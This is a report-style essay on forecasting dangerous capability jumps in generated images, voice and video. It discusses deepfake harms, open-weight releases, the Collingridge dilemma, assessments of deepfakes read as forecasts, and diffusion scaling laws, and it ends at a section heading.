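# Forecasting dangerous capability jumps in generative media before release

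## What counts as a dangerous jump in generated images, sound and video

Generative media are images, sound or video that a trained model produces from a prompt or from reference material, such as a photograph of the person the user wants to see. These outputs have improved since the late 2010s, mostly by small steps and now and then, as it looked to people outside the laboratories, by large ones. A capability jump is an improvement larger or earlier than the previous public trend led observers to expect. Many jumps matter mainly to film-makers and advertisers. A few make it easier to defraud people or to humiliate them with invented pictures, and those are worth foreseeing before the developer releases the model, because control gets harder as a technology spreads. (Students of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma: while control is still easy, nobody knows the effects yet.)

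### How the models work

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer collects an enormous number of captioned images or clips, adds random noise to them, and has the model estimate the added noise from the noisy version and the caption. A program measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next estimate slightly more accurate. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. A diffusion transformer does this with the transformer architecture, the design behind chatbots. Some developers instead use autoregressive models, which build a clip piece by piece, much as a language model writes text word by word. The investment firm Activant Capital gives xAI's Grok Imagine as the clearest example.

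A user steers the process with a prompt, which the model turns into numbers that influence every denoising step. Each run starts from fresh noise, so the same prompt gives a different clip each time. Newer models also accept reference photographs, clips and voice recordings. These matter more than the prompt for impersonation, because they let a user depict a private person whose face appears nowhere in the training data.

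Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on data held out from training, so a low value means that the model has learned something beyond its training examples. MAGI-2, a video model from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, has 480 billion parameters, of which about 28 billion are active at a time, and it trained on 4 trillion tokens (small chunks of text, pictures and sound), according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying active parameters by tokens and then by six, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations for MAGI-2 if it passed over the data once. The preview version, released in August 2026, had about 6 billion active parameters and trained on around a third of the data. By the same rough estimate, Sand.ai increased training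 compute about fourteenfold between the two versions, which it released three months apart.

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them after release. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send in prompts, so the developer can filter requests or shut the service down.

### From face swaps to thirty-second clips

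- Late 2017: a Reddit user who goes by "deepfakes" posts pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. The name sticks. A deepfake is generated or altered media that shows a real person saying or doing what they did not.
- 2022: text-to-image models reach the public, among them OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Midjourney and the open-weight Stable Diffusion.
- 2023: voice cloning becomes cheap, as services such as ElevenLabs let customers copy a voice from a short recording.
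- February 2024: OpenAI previews Sora, which makes video from text.
- May 2025: Google releases Veo 3, which generates speech and sound effects together with the picture.
- 30 September 2025: OpenAI releases Sora 2, with synchronised dialogue and an app in which users can insert their own likeness into a scene.
- 26 April 2026: OpenAI closes the Sora app and website.
- Autumn 2026: Kling 4.0 (15 October), Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (5 November) and MAGI-2 (25 November) come out within six weeks of one another.

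OpenAI's announcement *Sora 2 is here* (2025) presented the model as a jump straight to what "may be the GPT‑3.5 moment for video", a reference to the language model behind the first ChatGPT. Sora 2 did not keep its lead. Around the time OpenAI shut Sora down, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Sora 2 Pro nineteenth among text-to-video models, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power. Deepfakes were not the reason for the closure, though AP (2026) recalled the alarm the app had caused in Hollywood and elsewhere. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since described a plan to bring it back.

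By late 2026, sound is standard and clips usually run 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' summary of the November rankings, *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) reports that Google's newest model makes 15-second clips for 30% less than before, and that free users can try some of its features. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, makes clips of up to 30 seconds in 4K, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. MAGI-2 also makes 30-second clips. It ranked first on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video list, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and at about a tenth of Seedance's price, according to 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026). Thirty seconds of 1080p video costs 15 yuan, about two US dollars. Users can supply up to ten images, five clips and five sound recordings as reference, or have the performer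 in a finished video speak another language, with the lips redrawn to match.

Users who work with AI video models every day still complain that a character's face changes from one shot to the next and that shop signs come out as gibberish, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, which set out to test four leading models in November. These faults matter a good deal to someone making a drama series but much less to someone who needs eight convincing seconds of one face.

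### The dangers

Impersonation fraud uses a copied voice or face to obtain money or access, for instance in a phone call that seems to come from a relative in trouble or a company's finance director. The copy has to convince the victim for only a few minutes, often over a poor line, so a voice model can be good enough for fraud long before it is good enough for a film.

Sexual images made without consent put a real, recognisable person into a sexual picture or video. They do harm even when every viewer knows a model made them. Realism is therefore a weak guide to this danger, and the face swaps of 2017 hurt people even though they now look crude. Child sexual abuse imagery shows minors in sexual situations, and offenders can generate it from photographs of real children or from prompts alone. For both kinds of image, the danger depends heavily on whether a capable model is available without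 filters.

Political deception means invented footage of politicians, elections or wars. Part of the damage is that people stop trusting genuine footage. Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness, in remarks collected in BHRRC's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, said that six months of Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure what they are seeing, "both when it matters and when it doesn't matter". He gave conflict footage from Iran as one example and expected the consequences to outlast the app.

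A dangerous jump is a capability jump that takes a model past a threshold where one of these abuses becomes markedly easier. Many jumps are harmless. When Sand.ai scaled up MAGI-2, for example, its team found abilities it had not expected. Given a picture of a sudoku, the model produced a video in which the correct digits appeared one after another, without a language model solving the puzzle first. The episode still shows that a developer's own staff can be surprised by what a model can do. 量子位 reported that later training for attractive footage made these abilities harder to trigger, so a tester who sees only the finished product may underestimate the model's capabilities.

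Danger can also grow without a jump in quality. In 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of its video model H3, which Artificial Analysis ranked second in text-to-video and third in image-to-video, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. The release hardly changed the best available quality, but MiniMax no longer had sole control of a model close to the best. The company wrote that once the weights are out, developers "can deploy and modify them independently".

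### Four dates that people confuse

"When did this become possible?" has at least four answers for any one model. Here they are for Sora 2.

| Stage | Sora 2 |
|---|---|
| The capability exists inside the laboratory | "Several months" before release, when the Sora team was already putting its own members into clips |
| The developer shows it | 30 September 2025 |
| The public can use it | From 30 September 2025, by invitation, in the United States and Canada |
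| The weights are open | Never |

Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the moment the capability is widely available. OpenAI's staff had months of lead time for Sora 2, while outsiders who waited for the announcement had only the period in which invitations slowly spread. OpenAI showed the original Sora in February 2024 but didn't give the general public access until December, as EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership* noted. That gave ten months of lead time to anyone who took the demonstration as a warning. The gap also means that two people who forecast "convincing text-to-video in the first half of 2024" could disagree about whether they had been right, if one counted from the demonstration and the other from public access.

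The release of a model's weights should be dated separately because it cannot be undone. OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March 2026 and shut the app and website a month later. Programmers could keep using the model through the API, the interface that connects it to other software, until 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. By contrast, MiniMax cannot shut down copies of H3 that other people hold. It could still have withdrawn the model during a short period when it had promised the weights but not released them. DataNorth AI's *MiniMax releases MiniMax H3* reports that H3 was then available through MiniMax's API and consumer app. MAGI-2 was at the same stage when it was released in November, as Sand.ai promised the weights "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

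A hosted model like Sora 2 has no fourth date of its own, but a rival's downloadable model can provide one. If voters ranked H3 second in text-to-video a few months after Sora 2 Pro had dropped to nineteenth, then within about a year of Sora 2's release people could download a model that viewers broadly prefer to it. Those rankings measure only general appeal, so H3 may or may not copy a particular person's face as well as Sora 2 does.

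### What a forecast can be about

Forecasters who predict "better deepfakes next year" may mean any of several quantities, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Loss is the easiest measure to define. A computer calculates it, and a developer can track it throughout training. But no one can tell from average prediction error whether a bank clerk will believe a cloned voice, and outsiders rarely see the figure.

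Perceived quality is what people think of the output. Artificial Analysis shows visitors two clips without naming the models, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into an Elo rating, a relative score computed from pairwise choices. MAGI-2 averaged 1150.3 over four tasks, against 998.5 for its preview version. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means viewers would choose the newer model's clip about seven times in ten. Other rankings also reflect product restrictions. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, gave zero marks whenever a model could not deliver a clip because of limits on showing real people, a cap on length or content review, according to 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026). Seedance 2.5 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash both lost points this way. A forecaster who reads those scores as a measure of capability will underrate models with working filters, whose underlying ability would matter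 if the filters failed.

Crossing a dangerous threshold is a narrower event. It would happen, for example, when a model first makes clips of a known politician that viewers can't tell from real ones, or first copies a voice from ten seconds of audio well enough to pass a bank's telephone check in half of all attempts. A model with an unremarkable Elo rating might cross such a threshold while the top-rated model still falls short of it.

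Harm is what happens to people, such as having their money stolen, being depicted without their consent or being misled as voters. It depends on the model, criminals' habits, what platforms remove, prices and the law. Harm can appear years after a capability does, or with the first crude version, as it did in 2017.

Whichever of these it concerns, a testable forecast contains a quantity, a threshold, a date and a probability. For example, "There is a 40% chance that by 31 December 2026 an open-weight model will have ranked first on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video list." The quantity is rank on the list, the threshold is first place, and anyone can look up the answer when the date comes. "Open models will soon catch up in video" can't be checked this way because it has none of the four parts.

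Even so, people would have disagreed about whether the events of 2026 made that sentence true. MAGI-2 reached first place in November, but its weights had not yet been released. MiniMax had released H3's weights but withheld two components, one for high resolution and one that prepares the user's prompt. H3's first place was also on a different list, for video editing. So the forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. These should state how much of a model must be downloadable, by when, and whether a later release counts retroactively.

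Numerical thresholds need the same care. In mid-2026 snapshots, the leader in image-to-video without sound had a rating of 1,365 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* page, while two models shared the top of its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* at 1,211. The difference doesn't show which models were better, because each list has its own competitors and votes. A forecast that "a model will pass 1,300" would already have been true on the first list but unresolved on the second.

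## The Collingridge dilemma and what technology assessment asks of a forecast

A forecast with a threshold, a date and careful resolution criteria can still arrive too late to use. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely social effects to inform decisions about it, and people in the field have argued about this timing problem for more than forty years. Most start from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a researcher in the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University.

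### The argument

Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change the technology. He thought these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. While a technology is young, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify interfering. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

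Collingridge's example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the polluted air, the lead in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but by then so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment.

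Collingridge never set the dilemma out as a formal argument. Croy does it for him, roughly like this:

- A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow.
- If it is at an early stage, control is not possible.
- If it is at a late stage, control is not feasible.
- So control is either not possible or not feasible.

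The argument is valid, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to give up a premise.

The Collingridge dilemma combines an information problem, the lack of knowledge at the start, with a power problem, the lack of leverage later. People learn what a technology does to a society by using it widely, and wide use also makes it hard to change. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces this tension to the fact that effects show up only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Waiting therefore brings more knowledge but less control. By testing before release, developers try to gain some of that knowledge from a small trial they can still stop.

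The Collingridge dilemma fits generative media unevenly. A developer with a hosted service can watch millions of people use it and still switch it off, as OpenAI did with the Sora app (though that did nothing about rival models). With an open-weight model, the developer gives up control on the day of release, before anyone has learned from wide use. By contrast, the car took decades to become entrenched, and people were learning about its effects in the meantime.

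### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought it hopeless to rely on better forecasts. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that error is unavoidable and that nobody can fully justify a decision in advance. He therefore rejected Bayesian decision methods, in which the decision-maker gives each possible outcome a probability and picks the action with the best expected result. These methods suit decisions under risk, where someone can at least list the outcomes. But he argued that people make decisions about a new technology under ignorance, when they may not have thought of the outcome that turns out to matter.

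So Collingridge worked on the power problem instead. He advised making decisions that are corrigible, or easy to correct. If a corrigible decision turns out to be wrong, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, while losses are still small, and correct it soon. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring low fixed costs where the cost of a remedy is unknown, building many small units instead of a few huge ones, and moving in small steps. The last idea owes a lot to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that small changes, negotiated among the people they affect, avoid the worst errors of central planning.

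Collingridge tested the advice on system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he drew from these cases: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A video model looks fairly harmless by most of these signs. It needs a lot of capital, but Sand.ai released two versions of MAGI-2 three months apart, and OpenAI abandoned Sora without having to dismantle any infrastructure. However, an open-weight release is irreversible because the weights can be copied, and none of the four signs covers copying, so anyone who applies Collingridge's remedy to generative media has to add it as a fifth.

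Collingridge also described how a forecast can do harm. In what he called the hedging circle, energy planners assume high growth in demand to be safe, and build the power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast looks right. Something similar could happen in AI if a company justified building a capability by predicting that its rivals would soon have it. If the rivals did the same, the predictions would come true because the companies had acted on them.

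A forecaster's warning is usable when the lead time is at least as long as the response time, the time people need to change course. Better forecasting lengthens the lead time, while Collingridge's remedy is to shorten the response time. A bank that can drop voice recognition within a week needs very little warning about cloned voices, whereas one that needs two years to replace it depends heavily on its forecasters. On this view, forecasting and the ability to change course compete for the same money, and Collingridge would have spent nearly all of it on the latter.

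### How much prediction the remedy needs

Croy objects that Collingridge dismisses forecasts that his own approach needs. Corrigibility costs money, so somebody has to decide how much to spend on it, and that decision requires a forecast. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Knowing that mistakes will happen also doesn't show that they will be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy adds that if ignorance were complete, there would be no reason to prefer the flexible option to any other.

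A forecast can be imprecise and still be enough to decide what to do. Suppose that a bank identifies telephone customers by voice, and that keeping a second method ready costs $1 million a year. If cloned voices start getting through and the bank has no second method, it loses an extra $20 million. The second method is therefore worth having if the chance of this happening within the year is above 1/20, or 5%. A forecast of 15% to 40% is precise enough for the bank to decide, but a forecast of 1% to 10% is not, because the threshold falls inside that range. Collingridge would object, with some reason, that the bank has assumed it knows what can go wrong, but the bank still has to decide whether to spend the money.

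Croy responds to the dilemma by arguing that most technologies are somewhere between too new to predict and too old to change, where people can predict some things to some degree. He compares the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, whose consequences were much easier to forecast because people had lived with cars for most of a century. Genus and Stirling similarly write that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from similar decisions, even if nobody yet knows how the new technology will operate.

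The video generators of 2024 were much more like the electric car. Years of face swaps and cloned voices had already provided good evidence of how a better video model might harm people. Forecasters still could not look up when such a model would arrive, what it would cost to use, or how many people would misuse it. This seems to me the main reason Collingridge's pessimism goes too far here, since he thought the hardest part was working out what kind of harm to expect.

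### Objections to the dilemma itself

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions in Collingridge's argument, about time, knowledge and power. He assumes that development runs from an early stage to a late one, though he is vague about where either begins. He takes knowledge to mean factual predictions of consequences. He also imagines a controller, usually a government, who stands outside the technology and adjusts it much as an engineer adjusts a machine.

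They doubt all three. Much modern research is what they call technoscience, work that serves practical purposes from the start, so an assessor can examine those purposes before there are any consequences to predict. Researchers can also steer their own work, so control doesn't have to come only from a ministry. This approach helps with Sora 2, because OpenAI designed its app to put real faces into invented footage, and nobody needed a forecast to see that it would. It helps less with the face swaps of 2017, which were not on any research agenda.

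Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued in 2018 that the dilemma simply restates the "pacing problem", in which technology changes exponentially while law and institutions change step by step. The two overlap, but faster lawmaking would solve only the pacing problem. Even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would not have known in 1908 what to put in a law about cars.

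Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge and complain mainly that scholars quote his dilemma but ignore his remedy. They also criticise him for not saying how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them influence over it. For sexual deepfakes, the affected people are easy to identify, since the victims are overwhelmingly women, but giving them influence is harder. A woman whose photograph someone feeds into a model is not the developer's customer and has no say in when the model is released.

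Their account also bears on whose forecasts to trust. Collingridge thought that experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commission their work. Genus and Stirling recall Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Before a video model is released, its developer's staff are in a similar position because few others have seen what it can do. Collingridge wanted experts to disagree in public, which is difficult when they all work for the same company.

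Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2019) raised a different difficulty, which is that a technology can change the values people use to judge it. They studied online comments about Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, and found people already rethinking what privacy meant. If Sam Gregory is right that Sora made it normal to be unsure what one is seeing, something that would have alarmed viewers in 2020 may not seem harmful to viewers in 2030. A forecast of "public alarm about fake footage" could then turn out wrong even though the footage had become far more deceptive.

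### Conditional forecasts

Some scholars advocate looking ahead without trying to predict. David Guston's anticipatory governance combines foresight with public engagement and with social scientists working alongside researchers in the laboratory. He compares anticipation to exercise, which builds a general capacity to respond. Genus and Stirling describe the wider responsible innovation movement as also treating anticipation as a way to explore possibilities. The approach suits the ignorance Collingridge described well, but a regulator with one budget and several possible futures still has to decide which to prepare for.

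In a 2007 critique of speculative ethics in writing about nanotechnology, Alfred Nordmann criticized exploring possibilities too freely. He described how an author begins with "if this ever becomes possible" and ends by demanding action now, as though the "if" had been settled. Because attention is limited, imagined problems can take it away from real ones.

Seth Lazar reviews objections of this kind in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and accepts several of them. He writes that people who predicted synthetic content alone would destroy democratic institutions were premature, and that they made the common error of inferring a technology's social effects from its internal properties. He still defends looking ahead within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from today's systems and institutions.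 Within that range, he argues, an author should ask which hazards would follow if plausible extensions of current systems acquired a given capability. He doesn't think this requires predicting how everything will turn out.

Lazar's example of success is discrimination by machine-learning systems. Researchers warned about it early, developers and institutions responded, and the harm has so far been smaller than the warnings might have suggested. If the response reduced the harm, a good warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. But Lazar asserts this cause without measuring it, and any forecaster whose predicted disaster didn't happen could make the same defence. Testing the claim would require comparing places that heeded the warning with places that didn't.

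A conditional forecast also leaves a gap that Nordmann's objection exposes: somebody has to say how likely the condition is. The relation between the two jobs is simple to write down. For a harm and a capability within some fixed period,

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm if capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm if no capability).

Engineers and forecasters of AI progress can estimate P(capability). The two conditional probabilities belong to technology assessment because they depend on criminals, platforms, police and audiences, and a video model's benchmark score has no direct bearing on them. The last term, which covers harm without the capability, is easy to forget. For sexual deepfakes it was already large in 2017, when the tools were crude, so a forecaster who waited for realistic video before expecting harm would have been badly wrong. For convincing impersonation of a finance director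 on a live video call, it is much smaller, and the date of the capability matters much more.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have recently faced a version of Collingridge's problem with general-purpose AI, including image and video generators such as Sora and Veo 3. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "evidence dilemma": capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may choose measures that don't work or do damage, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations published in July 2026, similarly warns that conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed.

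In Collingridge's 1980 version of the dilemma, the problem with acting early was only that regulators knew too little. Bengio and colleagues also worry that early action can entrench ineffective interventions. Regulation can become hard to change once agencies and compliance departments grow up around it, so Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct applies to the law as much as to the technology. A labelling rule that expires after two years unless parliament renews it is easier to correct than a permanent one.

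Bengio and colleagues also identify an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. If so, testing can reveal some of a model's effects before release, but others will become clear only once the model is widely used.

Where generated media stand in this dilemma depends on which evidence one asks for. The same report counts harms from AI-generated media among the risks that "now have robust empirical evidence", though it warns that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Governments already have enough proof that people use these models for scams and for sexual images of real women, so they don't need to wait for more. But they have very little evidence of whether a new model has made either abuse twice as common. This is a problem for forecasters, because without a decent count of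 today's cases nobody can check a prediction about next year's.

### Assessments of deepfakes, read as forecasts

Technology assessors began writing about deepfakes within a few years of the first face swaps. In December 2019, the European Science-Media Hub's *Deepfake, shallowfake and speech synthesis* called the technology "far from perfect" and inferred that there was still a window of opportunity to prepare society, institutions and regulation before it became perfect. This forecast holds up reasonably well for video, since OpenAI first showed Sora more than four years later. But the article didn't estimate when the window would close, and it linked the danger to perfect deepfakes, even though imperfect face-swapped videos had already harmed women in 2017.

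The fullest of these assessments is *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* by van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues (2021), a study for the European Parliament led by the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch technology-assessment body. They reviewed the literature and existing policy, interviewed nine experts and had experts review their policy options. One of their research questions was about the "five-year development potential" of deepfake techniques. They finished the manuscript in July 2021, so that five-year period ended in July 2026, after OpenAI had launched Sora and shut down the app.

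The study correctly predicted that deepfake tools would keep getting cheaper, better and easier to use, and it judged mass production and distribution of deepfakes "very likely". The underlying methods changed more than its account suggests. It describes deepfake programs as commonly using generative adversarial networks, which analyse a set of images and produce new ones of comparable quality, and autoencoders, which extract facial features and rebuild the face with a different expression. The techniques it illustrates include replacing a face, morphing two faces together and making a body move like a puppet. Most of today's video generators use diffusion instead and can create a whole scene from a sentence. The study discusses text as a way of writing lines that sound like the target, but four years later people also commonly used text prompts to generate the video itself.

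The change of method mattered less than it might have, because van Huijstee and colleagues defined a deepfake mainly by what viewers see. Their definition requires AI but no particular kind, so it still applied after the change. They even warned that it may be "practically impossible" to anticipate whether a particular technology will be used to create deepfakes. They also spread their policy options over five points of intervention: the technology, the people who create deepfakes, circulation, the person depicted and the audience. Support for victims and a platform's duty to remove material work the same way whichever model produced the video.

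One policy option shows the risk of relying on a technical forecast. In its summary of the options, the Rathenau Institute suggests limiting the spread of the latest detection tools so that makers of deepfakes can't study them and learn to evade them. Whether this is wise depends on how quickly the makers would catch up anyway, and the institute concedes that the limits could keep the tools from people with legitimate uses.

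The study is weaker on harm. Its table lists twenty risks, from bullying and payment fraud to damage to the scientific system and national security, but gives no probabilities or dates, so events can hardly contradict it. They can't do much to confirm it either, because a false insurance claim and a stolen election count equally. Van Huijstee and colleagues also trace how harm to one person can spread to an organisation and then to society, using the examples of a pornographic video, a doctored sound clip offered as evidence in court and a false political statement. A forecaster could turn each step into a question with a number and a date, but the study, which was meant to inform legislators, doesn't do this.

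*Risk governance and the rise of deepfakes* (2021), published by the International Risk Governance Center in Lausanne, separates harm to individuals, organisations and society and offers a simple framework for deciding which to deal with first. An assessor who sets priorities commits to more than one who only lists risks, because the order can turn out to be wrong, but still hasn't forecast when to expect the harm.

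Security bodies had to make slightly firmer forecasts. Biometric Update's *Europol finds urgent actions needed to counter criminals using deepfakes* contrasts two judgements made about two years apart. A NATO strategic communications panel concluded that deepfakes were not a major threat, partly because audiences had grown wary of misinformation. Europol later thought it "highly likely" that criminals and others would make increasing use of them "in the months and years ahead". Both could be right, since the panel was considering faked leaders giving orders to troops and Europol was largely considering crime. Europol's statement gives a rough probability but no amount or end date, so even one extra case a year would satisfy it.

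In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) asked 119 people, including news consumers, technology developers and content creators, to write scenarios about the harm generative AI might do in the news, then sorted the results by theme. This is a sensible response to the information problem, because someone outside the laboratory may think of a harm that no engineer would. The study covered only news, so it leaves out most telephone fraud and private sexual abuse. The scenarios also have no probabilities attached, so a regulator can use them to identify new harms but not to decide which ones to prepare for.

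## Predicting model quality from computing power and data

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to know beforehand how well the run will turn out. Engineers estimate this with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts validation loss from model size, data and training compute. Forecasters can use the same formula to estimate how much better the next model will be, as long as lower loss means more convincing output and they know the training budget.

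### Fitting the curve

To fit a scaling law, engineers first train a family of small models that differ in size and in how much data they see, and measure each one's loss. They choose a type of curve and have a program find the constants that best fit the measurements. Then they extend the curve to a bigger model, write down the predicted loss, and train that model to check the prediction. They need this check because a flexible curve can closely fit the losses of the small models and still mispredict those of larger ones.

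Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, followed this procedure for video. Several of them worked at Kuaishou, the company behind Kling. Their formula is

L(T, N) = (Tc/T)^αT + (Nc/N)^αN + L∞

where L is validation loss, T is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. The first term is the loss that comes from having too little data, and the second is the loss from having too small a model. L∞ is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because some of the noise in a clip is impossible to work out even in principle. The fit gave αT = 0.2917, αN = 0.3188 and L∞ = 0.4856, with Tc = 0.0373 and Nc = 0.0082 setting the scale of the first two terms.

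The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls as data and parameters increase. Ten times the data multiplies the data term by 10^−0.2917, or about 0.51, and ten times the parameters multiplies the size term by 10^−0.3188, or about 0.48. Suppose a model's loss is 0.686, with each term contributing 0.10. Ten times the data and ten times the parameters would shrink the terms to 0.051 and 0.048, lowering the loss to 0.585. Training compute is roughly proportional to size multiplied by tokens, so this 15% reduction takes about a hundred times as much compute. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss by less than 9%.

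The curve is also smooth, so a sudden drop in a developer's loss from one model to the next must come from a big increase in spending or a change of method.

Yin and colleagues fitted the curve to four models with between 17 million and 260 million parameters, trained on 2 to 12 billion tokens. They first had to tune the batch size (how many examples a model processes between adjustments) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), because video models were more sensitive to these settings than language models. They estimated how quickly the best model size grows with compute, once from the fitted formula and once directly from the runs. The two estimates differed by 30% with fixed settings and by less than 4% with tuned settings.

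They then trained two larger models to test the predictions. The first had 1.07 billion parameters, about four times as many as any model in the fit, and its loss was within 0.03% of the prediction. The second had 0.72 billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens, nearly twelve times as much data as any model in the fit, and the error was 0.15%. These predictions were very accurate, but the extrapolations were fairly short. MAGI-2 has about 26 times as many active parameters as the first model and was trained on nearly 29 times as much data as the second.

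Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and worked at low resolution, and they expect that larger, higher-resolution models would need a new fit. They did not study how resolution or frame rate changes the law, and they kept the learning rate constant throughout training. They measured only loss, since the field has no standard metric for video quality.

### Larger studies in 2026

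Three studies in the summer of 2026 went further. Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, a paper from Adobe Research, fitted separate laws for images and for low-resolution (180p) video, using 36 image runs and 30 video runs. Their formula has the same shape as Yin's. For video it is

L(N, D) = 0.124 + 8.07 N^−0.330 + 145.2 D^−0.394

where D is the number of visual tokens and N counts only the parameters that are active at a time. Ten times the size leaves 47% of the size term, which is very close to Yin's figure even though the two groups built their models quite differently.

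In *ABRA*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Luma AI, a company that builds generative models, studied only images. They trained six models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using up to about 10²² operations. They found that loss was lowest for a given amount of computing power at around 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual ratio for language models.

Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained video models from scratch on footage from car-mounted cameras. They used more than 200 training runs, with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, to predict the loss of a 9-billion-parameter model. Unlike the other groups, they had a fixed stock of footage, so they measured data by the number of clips used in training, including repeats.

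| Study | Trained on | Size exponent | Data exponent | Growth in best model size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Video | 0.32 | 0.29 | About 7 times |
| Ge and colleagues | Images | 0.32 | 0.34 | 9 to 11 times |
| Ge and colleagues | Video | 0.33 | 0.39 | 12 to 13 times |
| Chickering and colleagues | Images | No stable fit | No stable fit | About 10 times |
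| Besnier and colleagues | Driving video | 0.21 | 0.74 | No formula given |

The estimates in the last column differ on how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Yin's figures imply that most of it should go to more data, Chimera's video figures that slightly more should go to a larger model, and ABRA's image figures that the two should get equal shares. Chimera's video estimate is imprecise. The 80% range for its exponent is 0.47 to 0.80, which includes an even split. The disagreement matters less to a forecaster than to the developer paying for the compute. Chickering and colleagues found that training a model on twice the ideal amount of data raised its loss by less than 0.5% compared with the best model for the same compute, although training on too little data raised it much more.

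The data exponents are a bigger problem. Using ten times the data reduces the data term to 51% of its original size in Yin's fit, 40% in Chimera's and only 18% in the driving study. This may be partly because driving footage is much more uniform than general video, and because Besnier and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model's training over a fairly narrow range. Whatever the cause, a forecaster can't apply an exponent from one developer's paper to another developer's model with much confidence.

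L∞ does not establish a limit on realism either. Chickering and colleagues could not determine the constants of a formula like Yin's from their own data, because too many combinations fitted about equally well. They used a simpler curve based on compute alone, but its estimated floor still fell from about 0.39 to 0.005 when they left out their smallest model. Both versions fit the measured losses, although they imply very different limits on how low loss can go.

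The driving study has the most ambitious extrapolation test. Before training the 9-billion-parameter model, Besnier and colleagues predicted a loss of 0.0753, and the model reached 0.0781. They report this as an error of 3.6% on a model eight times larger than any they had used for the fit. That figure makes the forecast look better than it was, because their 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, and predicting no improvement would have given an error of only 6%. It is fairer to compare the actual improvement with the predicted one, and the actual improvement was less than two-thirds as large.

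Besnier and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the learning rate, which they had to cut to a tenth partway through because training had become unstable. This is plausible, but developers of other large models can expect similar surprises. The team also considers the original prediction confirmed because a curve fitted to the finished run levels off close to it, at 0.0748. But that figure is for unlimited training, whereas the prediction was for about ten million clips.

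None of these studies comes near the scale of a leading commercial model. The largest ABRA run used about 10²² operations, and MAGI-2 used roughly seventy times as many.

### From loss to what people see

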